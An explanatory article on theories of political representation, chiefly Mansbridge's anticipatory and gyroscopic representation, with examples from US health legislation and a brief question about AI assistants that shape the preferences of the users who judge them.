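# Anticipatory representation and the line between educating and manipulating voters

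## Representation by promise, and what it assumes about voters

In anticipatory representation, an elected official acts on the views she expects voters to hold at the next election. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge introduced the term in *Rethinking Representation* (2003). Elections are usually years apart, so the official has time to change the views by which voters will judge her. Sometimes she does this by explaining a hard problem honestly and sometimes by misleading people, and much of the article's interest lies in how to tell the two apart.

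Mansbridge started from an older, more familiar model in which candidates make promises, the winners keep or break them, and voters respond at the next election. She called this promissory representation. Most people still talk about politicians this way, and the model works well enough if we take voters' wishes as given.

### Principals and agents

A representative acts on behalf of other people, called her constituents. For a legislator, these are usually the residents of the district that elected her. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* set the terms for most later work, defined representing as making someone present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, a survey of this literature, restates the definition as speaking or acting for others in ways responsive to what they want.

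When one person acts for another, economists call the person acting the agent and the person she acts for the principal. Someone selling a house, for example, is the principal when she hires an estate agent. She cannot sit in on every viewing, the agent knows the market better than she does, and he might prefer a quick sale to a good one. So she gives him instructions at the start and makes his fee depend on the price. Voters have one crude tool, the vote, for both jobs. They use it to instruct, by choosing the candidate whose platform they like, and to sanction, by voting her out if she lets them down.

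Voters only need to instruct and punish representatives if the two sometimes want different things. Mansbridge's fieldwork had given her reason to doubt that they always do. *Beyond the Empirical-Normative Divide* (Williams 2012) describes an exercise she ran with the members of an urban crisis centre she called Helpline. She gave each member slips of paper bearing the members' names and asked them to lay the slips out on a diagram of concentric circles, with the most power in the middle. All but one placed the members at different distances from the middle. They were committed egalitarians, but to their surprise the inequality did not trouble them, because they trusted one another to do what was best for the organisation. Such trust comes more easily to colleagues who share a cause than to a legislator and half a million strangers, but the Helpline members with less power saw no need for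 a way to punish those with more.

### The promise on a time line

Mansbridge describes promissory representation using three points in time. At one election (Time 1), voters choose a representative and try to control what she does in office (Time 2) through the promises she made to win their votes. At the next election (Time 3), they decide whether she kept her word.

George H. W. Bush is the usual example of a politician who broke a campaign promise. In 1988 he won the American presidency after telling voters "read my lips: no new taxes". In 1990 he agreed to a budget that raised taxes, and in 1992 he lost. Sebők and Körösényi, two political scientists who study campaign pledges, note the widespread belief that the pledge lost him the election. That belief can't be tested, and there had been a recession in between, so the pledge may have hurt him less than people think. Still, the complaint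 was easy to understand, because a voter could hold the tax rise against Bush without any opinion on whether it was good policy.

In promissory representation, accountability means that voters can punish. Adam Przeworski, Susan Stokes and Bernard Manin defined it along these lines, calling a government accountable if citizens can keep incumbents who perform well and remove those who do not. In an older sense, closer to the word's roots, an official is accountable if she gives an account of what she did and why. Mansbridge has drawn attention to the difference, and either kind can exist without the other. Justices of the US Supreme Court publish long opinions explaining their decisions, but voters cannot remove them. A legislator in a marginal seat may fear the voters and still never explain anything to them. Promissory representation depends on the power to punish, though voters can decide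 more sensibly whether to use it if they have heard why a representative broke her promise.

Pitkin pointed out that if all we know about an official is that voters can remove her, we have no standard for how she ought to behave in the meantime. In promissory representation the promise supplies that standard, and it does so better the more specific it is. Anyone can check a promise to vote against closing the hospital, unlike a promise to "stand up for working families", which almost nobody can check.

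### Delegates, trustees and what people want

A representative can act as a delegate, who follows her constituents' expressed preferences, or as a trustee, who follows her own judgment of what is best, often for the country as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate with James Madison and the trustee with Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment and would betray them by sacrificing it to their opinion. A delegate can promise particular votes, and a trustee can promise to look after her constituents' long-run good.

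*What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) offers a two-part defence: elections let people remove widely disliked leaders with little harm to society, and officials' independence between elections, under the right institutions, makes their decisions better informed. The second part supports the trustee, who decides by her own judgment. But a promise to use good judgment is nearly impossible to break, so voters have little to hold her to. Empirical researchers tend to favour the delegate, at least when they design their studies. Matsusaka (2025) observes that many of them appear to have in mind a representative who must vote as a majority of her constituents would.

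The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the labels "delegate" and "trustee" combine three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment she relies on, and how much she responds to the threat of losing office. For example, a legislator might rely only on her own judgment but use it solely for her district's benefit. In reply, Mansbridge suggested in 2011 that theorists replace the "trustee" concept.

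The dispute rests on the difference between preferences and interests. A preference is what a person wants, and an interest is what would be good for her, whether or not she wants it at the moment. Someone with a bad tooth, for example, has an interest in seeing a dentist even if she would much prefer not to go. Pitkin thought that representation involves both. The representative must act in her constituents' interest, but she must also treat them as people capable of judging for themselves, whose wishes could always turn out to matter.

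Theorists disagree about how to identify people's interests. Some equate them with the preferences people express, and others apply an objective standard. If my interests are whatever I say I want, then a politician who changes what I say I want also changes my interests, and with them the standard by which I was going to judge her. This is an awkward consequence for the first approach, which otherwise sounds modest and democratic.

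### When the representative shapes the want

The delegate model works only if voters already have preferences when they instruct their representative. They tell her what they want, she does it or fails to, and they check whether she did. Economists call such preferences exogenous, meaning that something outside the process fixes them. If the representative has changed those preferences between Time 1 and Time 3, the voters' check is no longer independent of her.

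A hypothetical town of 1,000 voters has a swimming pool. At Time 1, 600 voters want to keep it and 400 want to sell the site. A councillor who favours selling votes for the sale, and for the next two years her newsletter carries articles about what the repairs would have cost. By Time 3, 200 people have changed their minds, so 600 now favour the sale. She runs for re-election on having done what the town wanted, which is true of opinion at Time 3 but not at Time 1. The poll numbers are the same whether or not the repair costs in her newsletter were accurate. If they were accurate, 200 people learned something about their pool, but if she made them up, she tricked those people into approving of what she did.

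Political scientists measure this sort of agreement for actual legislators and call it congruence. Matsusaka (2025, *Journal of Politics*) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. He studied laws that opponents had challenged by referendum, where representation had probably failed more often than usual, so he treats 66% as a likely lower bound for laws in general. He wanted to explain why some legislators match opinion better than others. A congruence figure alone cannot show how much of the match comes from legislators following opinion and how much from opinion following legislators.

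Looking at responsiveness, the tendency of legislators' votes to vary with their constituents' views, would not help either. Matsusaka warns against using it as a stand-in for congruence. Legislators from more conservative districts might reliably vote more conservatively even if every one of them was well to the left of her own voters. And even perfect responsiveness would not take the councillor's newsletter into account.

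A defender of promises can reply that if the councillor promised at Time 1 to keep the pool, she broke her word by selling it, whatever the town later came to think. She made the promise before she began trying to change opinions in office, and she cannot alter it afterwards. The other forms of representation that Mansbridge describes lack this advantage. But the voters who can punish her at Time 3 are the people whose minds she changed, and if they now like the sale, they will probably forgive her. The campaign before Time 1 was also an effort to change minds, so even the original instruction was partly the candidates' work.

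Constructivists go further and argue that the identities, interests and preferences of the represented take shape through the act of representing them. Thomas Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, helps explain this by separating two things a representative does. She acts for people, and she portrays them as something. The councillor acts for residents who were there before her. She also portrays them as taxpayers, where a rival might have portrayed them as swimmers, and some of them come to see themselves as she does. Representation can therefore partly shape a group that already existed.

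Disch (2011) identifies the problem this causes for research. Scholars expect representatives to respond to people's preferences, then find that those preferences depend on context. She blames the scholars' expectations, not the voters. Accepting her diagnosis doesn't require accepting the full constructivist position, only that officials sometimes change what voters want. The instruction "do what they want" is then incomplete unless it specifies whether it means what voters want before or after officials influence them.

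### Criteria for the other forms

In the 2003 article, Mansbridge examined kinds of representation that empirical researchers had described but that did not fit the promissory model. Besides anticipatory representation, she named gyroscopic representation, in which voters choose a representative because they share her convictions and she acts on those convictions, and surrogate representation, in which a representative acts for people outside her district, who cannot vote for or against her. Mansbridge held that none of these meets the criteria of accountability that theorists had developed for promises, but she did not conclude that they were illegitimate. She thought they called for different criteria, which she described as systemic, deliberative and plural.

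A dyadic criterion applies to one representative and her constituents, such as whether a councillor kept her promises to her town. A systemic criterion applies to the whole arrangement in which she operates, including parties, newspapers, rival politicians and other districts. For the swimming pool, applying a systemic criterion means finding out whether anyone else published the repair estimates and whether the swimming club had a way to answer the newsletter, since a slanted newsletter does less damage in a town with a good local paper.

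Aggregating preferences means adding them up, 600 on one side and 400 on the other. An aggregative criterion concerns whether the council gave each person's preference its proper weight. Deliberation is an exchange of reasons, and a deliberative criterion concerns whether the residents heard the relevant arguments, could reply to them, and ended up with a clearer idea of what was at stake for them. Williams explains that, in Mansbridge's view, people deliberate to discover where their interests conflict as well as to reach agreement. The swimmers and the taxpayers may learn that they want incompatible things, and a discussion that hid this from them would have gone badly. Mansbridge described her criteria in 2003 as deliberative "rather than aggregative". Williams draws a softer contrast, saying that the newer forms add to democratic legitimacy more through deliberation than through counting,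 and that both kinds of criteria apply to them.

Under promissory representation, a representative is judged mainly by whether she kept her promises. Mansbridge's criteria are plural because each form of representation has its own standards, and a representative may do well by some and badly by others. These standards are harder to apply. A voter can check a promise in an afternoon, while judging how well a whole town discussed its pool takes far longer, and sensible people will disagree. But checking promises alone would miss the dishonesty of a councillor who had promised nothing and invented the pool's repair costs.

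Theorists have asked when it is acceptable for a representative to change the voters who will judge her. They had politicians in mind, but a similar question arises for AI assistants, which people consult about work, money, health and politics. An assistant's answers can change what a user wants, and that same user then judges whether the answers were good. It is harder to say whether an answer that holds for politicians would also hold for an assistant, which nobody elected and which talks to each person separately.

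## How anticipatory representation works

In Mansbridge's account of anticipatory representation, voters look back at the end of a term and judge how it went. The representative forecasts their judgment while she still has decisions to make, and then acts on the forecast, tries to change the judgment, or does both. For example, a councillor who votes to sell the town's swimming pool two years before an election has to guess what residents will think on polling day if she wants to keep her seat.

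Anticipatory representation doesn't require a campaign promise. A legislator who never mentioned floods in her campaign still has to act when the river rises, and she will probably think about how voters will judge her response at the next election.

### Voters who look back

Retrospective voting means voting on how the last few years went rather than on what the candidates say they will do. The standard treatment is Morris Fiorina's *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981), which is based on national election surveys. A voter may not know the government's monetary policy, but she knows if she lost her job. Judging results takes much less effort than comparing platforms, so even a voter who ignores politics can do it.

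Fiorina separated simple judgments, which stay close to experience, from mediated ones, which involve an opinion about who handled things well. Whether a voter's family is better off than last year is a simple judgment, while whether the president is doing a good job with the economy is a mediated one. Mediated judgments had the stronger direct link to how people voted. This matters for anticipatory representation because mediated judgments are open to argument. A voter who lost her job knows that she lost it, but a politician might persuade her to blame somebody else. Fiorina also described party loyalty as a running tally of past judgments, which suggests a limit on such persuasion, since voters' earlier judgments still influence them.

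Manin, Przeworski and Stokes, in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, describe an idealised policy process that helps distinguish voters' retrospective judgments from their instructions. People's values and their beliefs about what policies will do together produce their policy preferences. Voters signal these preferences, politicians adopt policies, the policies and some luck produce outcomes, and voters judge the outcomes. A government is responsive if its policies match the signals, so the signals have to come first. Accountability belongs to the last stage, which is the one an anticipating representative focuses on. She can disregard all of today's letters and polls if she thinks people will like the results.

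There is an old dispute over whether a representative should do what voters want when a policy is adopted or what they would approve in retrospect. Manin and colleagues define representation as acting in the public's best interest and deliberately leave open which of these that means.

Their scheme also shows how a representative can change preferences without changing anyone's values. The councillor's newsletter changed what residents believed about the cost of repairs without criticizing swimming, and this was enough to change the preferences of 200 of them.

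### Anticipated reactions

In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their behaviour to the reaction they expect from someone who has power over them, so that person can influence them without doing anything. Suppose a clerk drops a proposal because he is sure his manager would hate it. The manager never hears about the proposal and gives no order, so someone who measured her influence by counting her orders would miss this case.

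Voters have this kind of power over a representative who wants another term. In promissory representation, it runs forward in time, from the voter at Time 1 to the representative at Time 2. In anticipatory representation, Mansbridge describes this power as running backward, from the voter at Time 3 to the representative at Time 2. An election in November cannot influence a vote cast the previous March, but the representative's belief in March about that election can. The later voters get roughly what they would have demanded if her belief is accurate, but if it is mistaken, she has deferred to an electorate that exists only in her expectations.

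The later voters are mostly the same residents, but they do not yet hold the opinions she is deferring to. A door-to-door survey of the town in March would not have found a majority for selling the pool.

This makes it hard to tell whether the town is controlling its councillor or she is controlling the town. If 200 residents were going to change their minds anyway because the roof had started to leak, then the town controlled her through her forecast, since she predicted the change but didn't cause it. But if they changed their minds only because of her newsletter, she was deferring to wishes she had created herself.

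### Voters who are not paying attention

Most people have no opinion about most bills, and many could not say how their representative voted on any of them. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that voters still constrain legislators on these votes. Legislators, he thought, consider what opinions people might form if a vote came to their attention, and how likely that is to happen. He called these opinions potential preferences. A legislator might avoid a tax vote that nobody has noticed because she anticipates the advertisement a challenger would make about it.

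The fear is realistic only if a voter can notice some effect on her life, connect it to a government decision, and connect that decision to something her own representative did. This is easy with a new charge on this year's tax bill but very hard with damage from thirty years of skipped bridge inspections, when the people responsible have usually retired. Arnold didn't expect voters to do all this unaided. Challengers and interest groups gain from finding and publicising unpopular votes, which gives some protection even to citizens who ignore politics.

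Representatives can also make it harder for voters to trace a policy back to them. Arnold described how leaders in Congress delay a law's costs, spread them thinly, or bundle an unpopular measure with others so that no single vote identifies its supporters. A representative who expects voters to dislike a policy can therefore drop it, win them over, or keep them from connecting it to her. In the last case, voters approve of her at Time 3 because they don't know what she did.

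Research has found that politicians also overestimate how aware citizens are of the questions they ask in parliament. A politician who makes this mistake will be more careful than she needs to be. Voters benefit from her caution, but only as long as she keeps overestimating their awareness.

### Does policy follow opinion?

Anticipation is difficult to measure because the legislator is responding to something that hasn't happened yet. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, asked whether US policy as a whole becomes more liberal or conservative after public opinion does. They measured opinion with an index of the public's "mood", which pools many survey questions to estimate whether Americans want more or less from government in a given year. They built several policy indicators each for the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, covering the 1950s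 to the early 1990s.

Stimson and colleagues distinguished two ways public opinion can affect policy. Elections can replace liberals with conservatives or the reverse. Officials who stay in office can also adjust, because they work out what the public's current views mean for their chances of reelection, a process the researchers called rational anticipation. For the government as a whole, they found that policy followed public mood roughly one for one on their scales. The House, whose members face election every two years, responded mainly through anticipation, while the Senate, with its six-year terms, responded mainly through turnover.

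This is good evidence that politicians look ahead. But in rational anticipation they use current opinion as a guide to the next election, while Mansbridge's representative forecasts opinions that voters may not hold yet. The two are nearly the same when opinion moves slowly and nobody can do much to change it, but they differ when the representative can change voters' minds, and these are the cases that worry people about anticipatory representation.

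Manin and colleagues also objected to the name "dynamic representation". By their definitions, the study measured responsiveness, because the public sent a message first and officials then followed it. Mood indices can't show whether the resulting policies did the public any good.

The order in which opinion and policy change doesn't always show whether legislators are responding to voters or persuading them. If opinion changes first, it is reasonable to suspect that policy followed. But policy may change first either because a legislator correctly forecast a change in opinion or because the legislator acted and then persuaded people. A statistician with only data on opinion and policy over time could not tell which had happened.

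Other evidence suggests that officials rarely persuade the whole public. Christopher Wlezien compared the American public to a thermostat in 1995, because when spending in an area goes up, people tend to want less additional spending there. If governments routinely persuaded people to like what they had just done, demand for more should rise instead. This doesn't settle much about individual laws, though, because someone who wanted more hospital spending and stopped asking after getting it has not necessarily rejected the increase.

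Matsusaka's work on individual roll-call votes is a stronger challenge. He found that legislators' own ideology influenced their votes much more than concern about losing the next election did. On his account, elections work mostly by selecting people who already agree with their districts and who then vote as they believe. He does not deny that legislators have an incentive to win re-election. But his finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are constantly recalculating, and it should lower our estimate of how much anticipation explains.

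It is weaker evidence against the kind of anticipation that includes persuasion. A legislator might fear her voters but still vote exactly in line with her ideology, and put all her effort into persuading them before polling day. Her roll-call record would look the same as if she never thought about voters. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look at what legislators do besides vote.

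### Polls that choose the words

In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that, on major policies, American politicians increasingly chose a policy for their own reasons, including their beliefs and the demands of party activists and donors, and then used polls to find the words that would sell it. The book calls the result "crafted talk". This argument challenges the common complaint that politicians, who spend a great deal of money on polls, simply follow them.

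Jacobs and Shapiro's longest case is President Clinton's attempt to overhaul American health insurance in 1993 and 1994. They interviewed officials and studied internal documents, and concluded that Clinton's goals and his advisers' policy ideas had determined the plan's main features. The pollsters' job was to help present it. They found that people responded well to the idea of security, and the bill became the Health Security Act. Opponents did their own research and talked about big government and what families might lose. Support fell from a clear majority in the autumn of 1993 to around 40% the following summer, and the plan died in Congress without a final vote.

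The other main case is the Republican majority that took over the House under Newt Gingrich in 1995. It wanted to slow the growth of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65, to help balance the budget. The party's polling showed that voters hated the idea of cuts, so its members spoke of preserving and protecting the programme, but they changed the plan itself much less than their wording.

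Jacobs and Shapiro thought that parties had grown further apart, which made it more damaging for a politician to abandon the policy her own side wanted. Changing the public's mind became the less damaging option, or seemed to be. They also thought politicians moved closer to public opinion as an election approached and there was less time left to change it.

This does not directly contradict *Dynamic Representation*, which measured a broad drift to the left or right over decades, whereas Jacobs and Shapiro looked closely at a few major fights. Government could follow the public's general direction and still try to win support for particular laws the public never asked for. The two health cases show that politicians on both sides try crafted talk at the same time, which protects voters to some degree. They don't show that it works, since Clinton's plan failed, and he vetoed the Republican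 budget and won re-election.

### A worked example

A constructed example makes it easier to see what happens to measured agreement when a representative can act on both policy and opinion. Put the possible policies on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means no spending on some programme and 100 means a great deal. The typical voter at Time 1 wants 20. The representative thinks the right answer is 60. She chooses a policy *p*, and she also chooses *s*, the number of points by which she shifts the voter's preference before Time 3. She wants to make this sum as small as possible:

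(*p* − 60)² + (*p* − (20 + *s*))² + *s*²/2

The first part is her loss from departing from her own view. The second is her punishment at the next election, which grows with the distance between the policy and what the later voter wants. The third is the effort of persuasion. Because the distances are squared, one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

If she cannot influence anyone, *s* is zero and she splits the difference, choosing 40. This is 20 points from the voter.

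If the representative can also persuade the voter, her best policy for any given shift *s* is halfway between 60 and the later voter's position, so *p* = 40 + *s*/2. For any given policy, she keeps persuading until another point of shift would do her as much harm as good, which happens when *s* = 2(*p* − 20 − *s*). Solving the two equations gives *s* = 20 and *p* = 50. The later voter wants 40, so the policy is 10 points from that position, but it is now 30 points from what the voter wanted at Time 1.

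A political scientist who surveyed voters at Time 3 would report that agreement had improved, with the gap down from 20 points to 10. One who had kept the old survey would report that it had got worse. Changing the cost of persuasion changes the size of the effect:

| Cost of persuasion | Shift in the voter | Policy | Gap to later voter | Gap to earlier voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion impossible | 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
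| High (2*s*²) | 8 | 44 | 16 | 24 |
| As above (*s*²/2) | 20 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Free | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In the last row agreement is perfect, and the representative has got everything she wanted.

The representative persuades the voter only because she cares about the policy. Without the first part of the sum, she wants only re-election, so she sets the policy at the voter's preferred 20 and has no reason to manipulate anyone, at least in a model this simple. If she cares three times as much about her own view as she did originally, she shifts the voter by 24 points and sets the policy at 56. Jacobs and Shapiro's account of polarised parties fits this pattern.

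As with the councillor's newsletter, the numbers are the same whether education or deceit produced the 20-point shift. Even honest education may not lead to a better policy. Suppose the shift was entirely honest and a well-informed voter would want 40. The representative who couldn't persuade anyone chose exactly 40, while the one who educated her voters chose 50, because their new views gave her room to move closer to her own. That result depends on the numbers in the example, and voters who understand a policy may have gained something valuable in itself. Still, the honesty of the persuasion is separate from the quality of the policy, and the gap at Time 3 doesn't measure either.

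### Three Medicare laws

Real representatives can't know in advance what later voters will want. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by 328 votes to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. It capped what elderly patients would pay for hospitals and doctors and added cover for prescription drugs. Voting for it looked very safe, because polls had shown that people liked the idea and AARP, the largest organisation of older Americans, supported the bill.

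Congress had made the beneficiaries pay for the new cover themselves. Everyone would pay a small extra premium, and better-off pensioners would owe a surtax of up to $800 in the first year. Many of those pensioners already had similar cover from a former employer or a private policy. The law did little about long stays in nursing homes, which many of them feared more. In August 1989 a crowd of angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, the chairman of the House committee that wrote tax law, and he got out and fled on foot. The House voted 360 to 66 for repeal that October, and Congress had repealed the law by the end of the year.

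Mansbridge's references include David King and Esther Scott's 1995 teaching case on the episode, written for Harvard's Kennedy School. Arnold's account explains much of what went wrong. The surtax was large, came early, and was easy to trace to one law. The benefits were harder to see, since most people don't have a catastrophic illness in any given year. Legislators had relied on people's approval of the idea to predict how they would feel about paying for it.

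Opponents of the law also tried to persuade voters, through a large mail campaign. Many pensioners who would have owed no surtax believed they would have to pay the full $800. A better explanation from Congress might have kept their support. It would have done less to persuade pensioners who understood that they were about to pay for something they already had.

Most people noticed the surtax only after the November 1988 election, and Congress gave in and repealed the law a year before the next one. Voters got the repeal without removing anyone from office over the law. Legislators expected one reaction from voters in 1988 and a very different one in 1989, and both times they acted before voters could respond at the polls.

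A later law, the Medicare Modernization Act of 2003, followed the opposite course. It added a prescription drug benefit and was widely unpopular around the time it passed. *Participation without Representation* (Bradley and Chen 2013) recounts that enrolment and user satisfaction then turned out higher than expected, and premiums lower. Bradley and Chen don't claim that legislators persuaded people to support the law, and using the benefit may have been enough to change their minds. But the experience gave politicians some reason to think that older voters could come to like a health law they had initially disliked.

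Bradley and Chen wanted to explain how Democrats in Congress had voted on the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which expanded health insurance mainly for people too young for Medicare. Older Americans vote at high rates and opposed the law more than any other age group. In Gallup polls soon after it passed, about 60% of them called it bad, compared with 40% of people under thirty. Bradley and Chen compared the votes with surveys from each district and found that the votes reflected the preferences of younger adults but not those of older ones.

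Bradley and Chen took this as a sign of anticipatory representation. The law closed a gap in Medicare's drug benefit and made several preventive services free. It also slowed the growth of Medicare spending by $390 billion over ten years, mostly by paying insurers and hospitals less, which was meant to keep the programme solvent for longer. Many older people had heard only about cuts. In one poll, 42% of them said the law would reduce their basic Medicare benefits, and 22% knew it would not. Democrats tried to explain in floor speeches what the law did for Medicare, which Bradley and Chen read as an attempt to educate older constituents about a law that served their interests.

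Bradley and Chen acknowledge that the same speeches fit Jacobs and Shapiro's account about as well. Democratic leaders designed the law and blocked amendments, no Republican voted for it, and both parties then described its effect on Medicare in whatever terms suited them. The same sentences can explain a law to voters or sell it to them. Bradley and Chen's use of "anticipatory representation" also differs slightly from Mansbridge's basic mechanism because they emphasise constituents' underlying interests. A legislator can serve those interests while fully expecting to be voted out for it. She is anticipating only if she believes that voters will come to approve, and a speech is only weak evidence of what she believes.

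If House Democrats expected older voters to come to support the law, most of them needed that to happen by November 2010, less than eight months after the vote. The party lost 63 seats and its majority that month, though a weak economy probably caused some of those losses. Polls did not regularly show more Americans favouring the law than opposing it until 2017.

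## Gyroscopic and surrogate representation

Tom Perriello, a first-term Democrat from a conservative part of Virginia, voted for the Affordable Care Act, defended it throughout the 2010 campaign, and lost his seat. Perhaps he expected his voters to come to support the law and misjudged how soon they would. Perhaps he thought the law was right and would have voted for it whatever they came to think. In that case he wasn't anticipating anyone's opinion. Mansbridge calls this gyroscopic representation, after the gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps its direction when its mount turns.

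### Choosing someone and leaving her alone

In gyroscopic representation, voters elect a candidate who already wants what they want, then let her act on her own. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, compares this to picking a horse that wants to run instead of relying on the whip. In the pure case, which she says never occurs, voters have no power over the representative and change what the legislature does by changing who sits in it.

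Suppose a woman who swims at the town pool every morning runs for the council because she cares about public places. Halfway through her term, a developer offers to buy the library, which nobody mentioned during the campaign. She made no promise about it, and she doesn't need to predict how anyone will react, because she already knows how she wants to vote. The residents who chose her for caring about the pool will probably be happy with the result.

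Mansbridge thinks Burke's trustee, who also relies on his own judgment, is only one kind of gyroscopic representative, and the least democratic kind. The word "trustee" suggests someone who knows better than the people he acts for, as when a parent puts money in trust to keep it out of a child's hands. Gyroscopic representatives often say they are "just like" their constituents, a claim Burke never made to the electors of Bristol. They also don't have to aim at the good of the whole country. A farmer could vote for a candidate purely because the candidate believes in farm subsidies and will always support them.

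There is some evidence that legislators behave this way. The economist John Lott found in 1987 that retiring members of Congress voted much as they always had, though they turned up less often. If fear of the voters had been shaping their votes, they should have started voting differently. Lott's result fits with Matsusaka's finding that legislators' own ideology drives most of their votes. It isn't conclusive, because a retiring member may still want her party's good opinion or a job as a lobbyist. The contrast that Stimson and colleagues found between the Senate and the House gives some support to both the gyroscopic and the anticipatory accounts.

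### Persuading voters about herself

A purely gyroscopic representative has no electoral reason to change anyone's mind during her term. She needs to influence voters before they choose her, and much of what she tells them is about herself. The political scientist Richard Fenno followed eighteen House members around their districts in the 1970s. In *Home Style* (1978), he described how they tried to show people that they were qualified, belonged there, and understood local problems. Members whom people trusted had more freedom to vote as they liked in Washington. Fenno saw members do little to educate their constituents, if educating means telling people things that might lose a member support.

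Voters can reasonably care what a candidate is like. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), Mansbridge argued that voters sometimes have good reason to want representatives who share their background, even if it means getting less of other things they value. One reason is that issues come up after the election that nobody thought to ask the candidate about. A candidate who has had the same experiences as her voters may react to those issues as they would.

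But a candidate can also fake this. If the councillor with the newsletter misled residents about repair costs, a surveyor could check her figures. A candidate who has never liked swimming but gets photographed at the pool every week before the election misleads residents about what she will do on questions that haven't come up yet, which a surveyor can't check. Voters' best protection is a candidate's record, which is one reason they know more about a sitting councillor than about a newcomer.

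Mansbridge gives two criteria for judging gyroscopic representation. Deliberation across the whole system should be good when people choose a representative, and voters should find it fairly easy to keep or replace her. If they choose well the first time, Mansbridge sees no reason in this model why they would ever want someone else, and the representative could stay until she retires. Term limits and the advantages of incumbency are therefore both problems, because term limits force out representatives voters want to keep and incumbency protects those they might prefer to replace.

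Mansbridge admits that the first criterion is hard to meet, because deliberation at the time of choosing mostly happens during election campaigns, and she has a low opinion of them. Strategists tell candidates not to answer attacks, since an answer keeps attention on their weakest subject. In the 2004 American presidential race, she says, John Kerry never fully responded to false attacks on his war record, and George W. Bush never responded to the charge that his government was rewarding companies for moving jobs abroad. The presidential campaign cost $718 million, and she thinks citizens were not much better informed at the end. This is her impression, and she cites no survey for it. If she is right, gyroscopic representation depends most on campaigns that do little to inform voters.

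The second criterion, that voters can easily remove a representative, causes a different difficulty. It gives her a reason to worry about what they will think of her, and she may shift to anticipatory representation. The pure gyroscopic model does not rely on the threat of removal, yet voters need some way to correct a bad choice.

### When selecting beats monitoring

Mansbridge later worked these ideas into a general account of principals and agents, first in the 2008 working paper *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* and then in a 2009 article with the same title. In the sanctions model, the principal assumes that the agent's aims differ from hers, so she watches him and rewards or punishes what he does. In the selection model, she looks for an agent who already shares her aims and then mostly leaves him alone.

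Selection can work only if the agent has his own reasons for wanting what the principal wants, apart from any reward she offers, and the principal can find this out from what she knows of his motives or from his past behavior. Mansbridge adds that the agent should have a reputation for competence and honesty that the principal can verify. Selection has the biggest advantage when the agent is hard to monitor, faces decisions that nobody can predict, and has to respond flexibly. A parent hiring a babysitter is in roughly this position. She can't list everything that might go wrong, and she won't be there to watch, so she spends her effort on checking references.

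To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a representative who doesn't share her voters' aims will do 40 units of damage over a term if nobody monitors her, and one who does share them will do none. Constant monitoring prevents all the damage but takes effort equivalent to 20 units. If voters choose carelessly, they have a 40% chance of getting someone who shares their aims. Without monitoring, they can then expect 24 units of damage on average (60% of 40), so monitoring is better. Now suppose that studying the candidates takes effort equivalent to 4 units and raises the chance to 80%. The expected damage without monitoring falls to 8, for a total loss of 12, so careful selection is the best option.

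It no longer has the lowest total if candidates are good at pretending. If the same effort raised the chance only to 50%, the total would be 24 again, and voters would have gained nothing by studying the candidates. So the case for leaving representatives alone depends heavily on how well voters can tell when candidates are pretending.

Monitoring may also make a willing agent worse. Mansbridge cites a 1971 experiment in which the psychologist Edward Deci had people solve three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions. In the second session, he paid one group for each puzzle they finished. In the third, while the experimenter was out of the room, that group did fewer puzzles than the unpaid group. Being paid seemed to have made the puzzles less enjoyable. Mansbridge thinks legislators who care about their work could react to threats in a similar way. This is plausible, but a student solving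 puzzles is in a very different position from a politician who wants to keep a powerful job, and psychologists have disagreed about how far Deci's result generalises.

Mansbridge still sees a role for sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that the selection and sanction models are always mixed in practice, and that the selection model has "selection at its core and sanctions at its periphery". One way to keep sanctions at the periphery is what Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called fire-alarm oversight in 1984, in which citizens and interest groups can raise the alarm when they come across wrongdoing. This takes much less effort than constant monitoring, but it works only for wrongdoing that outsiders can notice.

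### Giving reasons and answering questions

Mansbridge thinks a representative whom voters mostly leave alone still owes them an explanation. She calls a one-way explanation, like that in a Supreme Court opinion, narrative accountability. In deliberative accountability, the representative and voters ask and answer questions to find out whether they still want the same things and whether their reasons for agreeing have changed.

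If the councillor who loves public places votes to sell the library after all, she might publish a careful statement about the cost of the roof, which would be a narrative account. At a public meeting, a resident might ask why she never mentioned the offer of a grant, or tell her that the new building isn't on a bus route. She can't choose what people raise there the way she chose what went into her statement. She might also learn something, since she may have wanted the same thing as the residents all along and not known about the buses.

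Mansbridge wants these exchanges even when representatives are honest and capable, for two reasons. Such representatives still make mistakes because they don't know what life is like for everyone their decisions affect. And if they are very good at their jobs, citizens may leave everything to them and become less capable themselves. She suggests, as an experiment, that a petition with enough signatures should force the officials behind an unpopular policy to attend a public hearing, answer objections and explain their reasons. She recognises that elected politicians have little incentive to create such procedures. The number of constituents is also a problem. An American House district has about 760,000 residents, and a member who met 200 of them every week would need more than seventy years to meet everyone, so most will get the narrative kind at best.

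### Rehfeld's objection and Mansbridge's reply

Each of the three questions that Rehfeld found bundled into "trustee" (aims, source of judgment and response to sanctions) has two basic answers, which makes eight possible kinds of representative. One is Burke's trustee, who aims at the good of the whole, trusts her own judgment and doesn't respond much to sanctions. If any one of her answers changes, the familiar labels no longer fit. For example, a member with a very safe seat who always votes as her party leader advises doesn't respond to the threat of losing office, but she isn't using her own judgment either.

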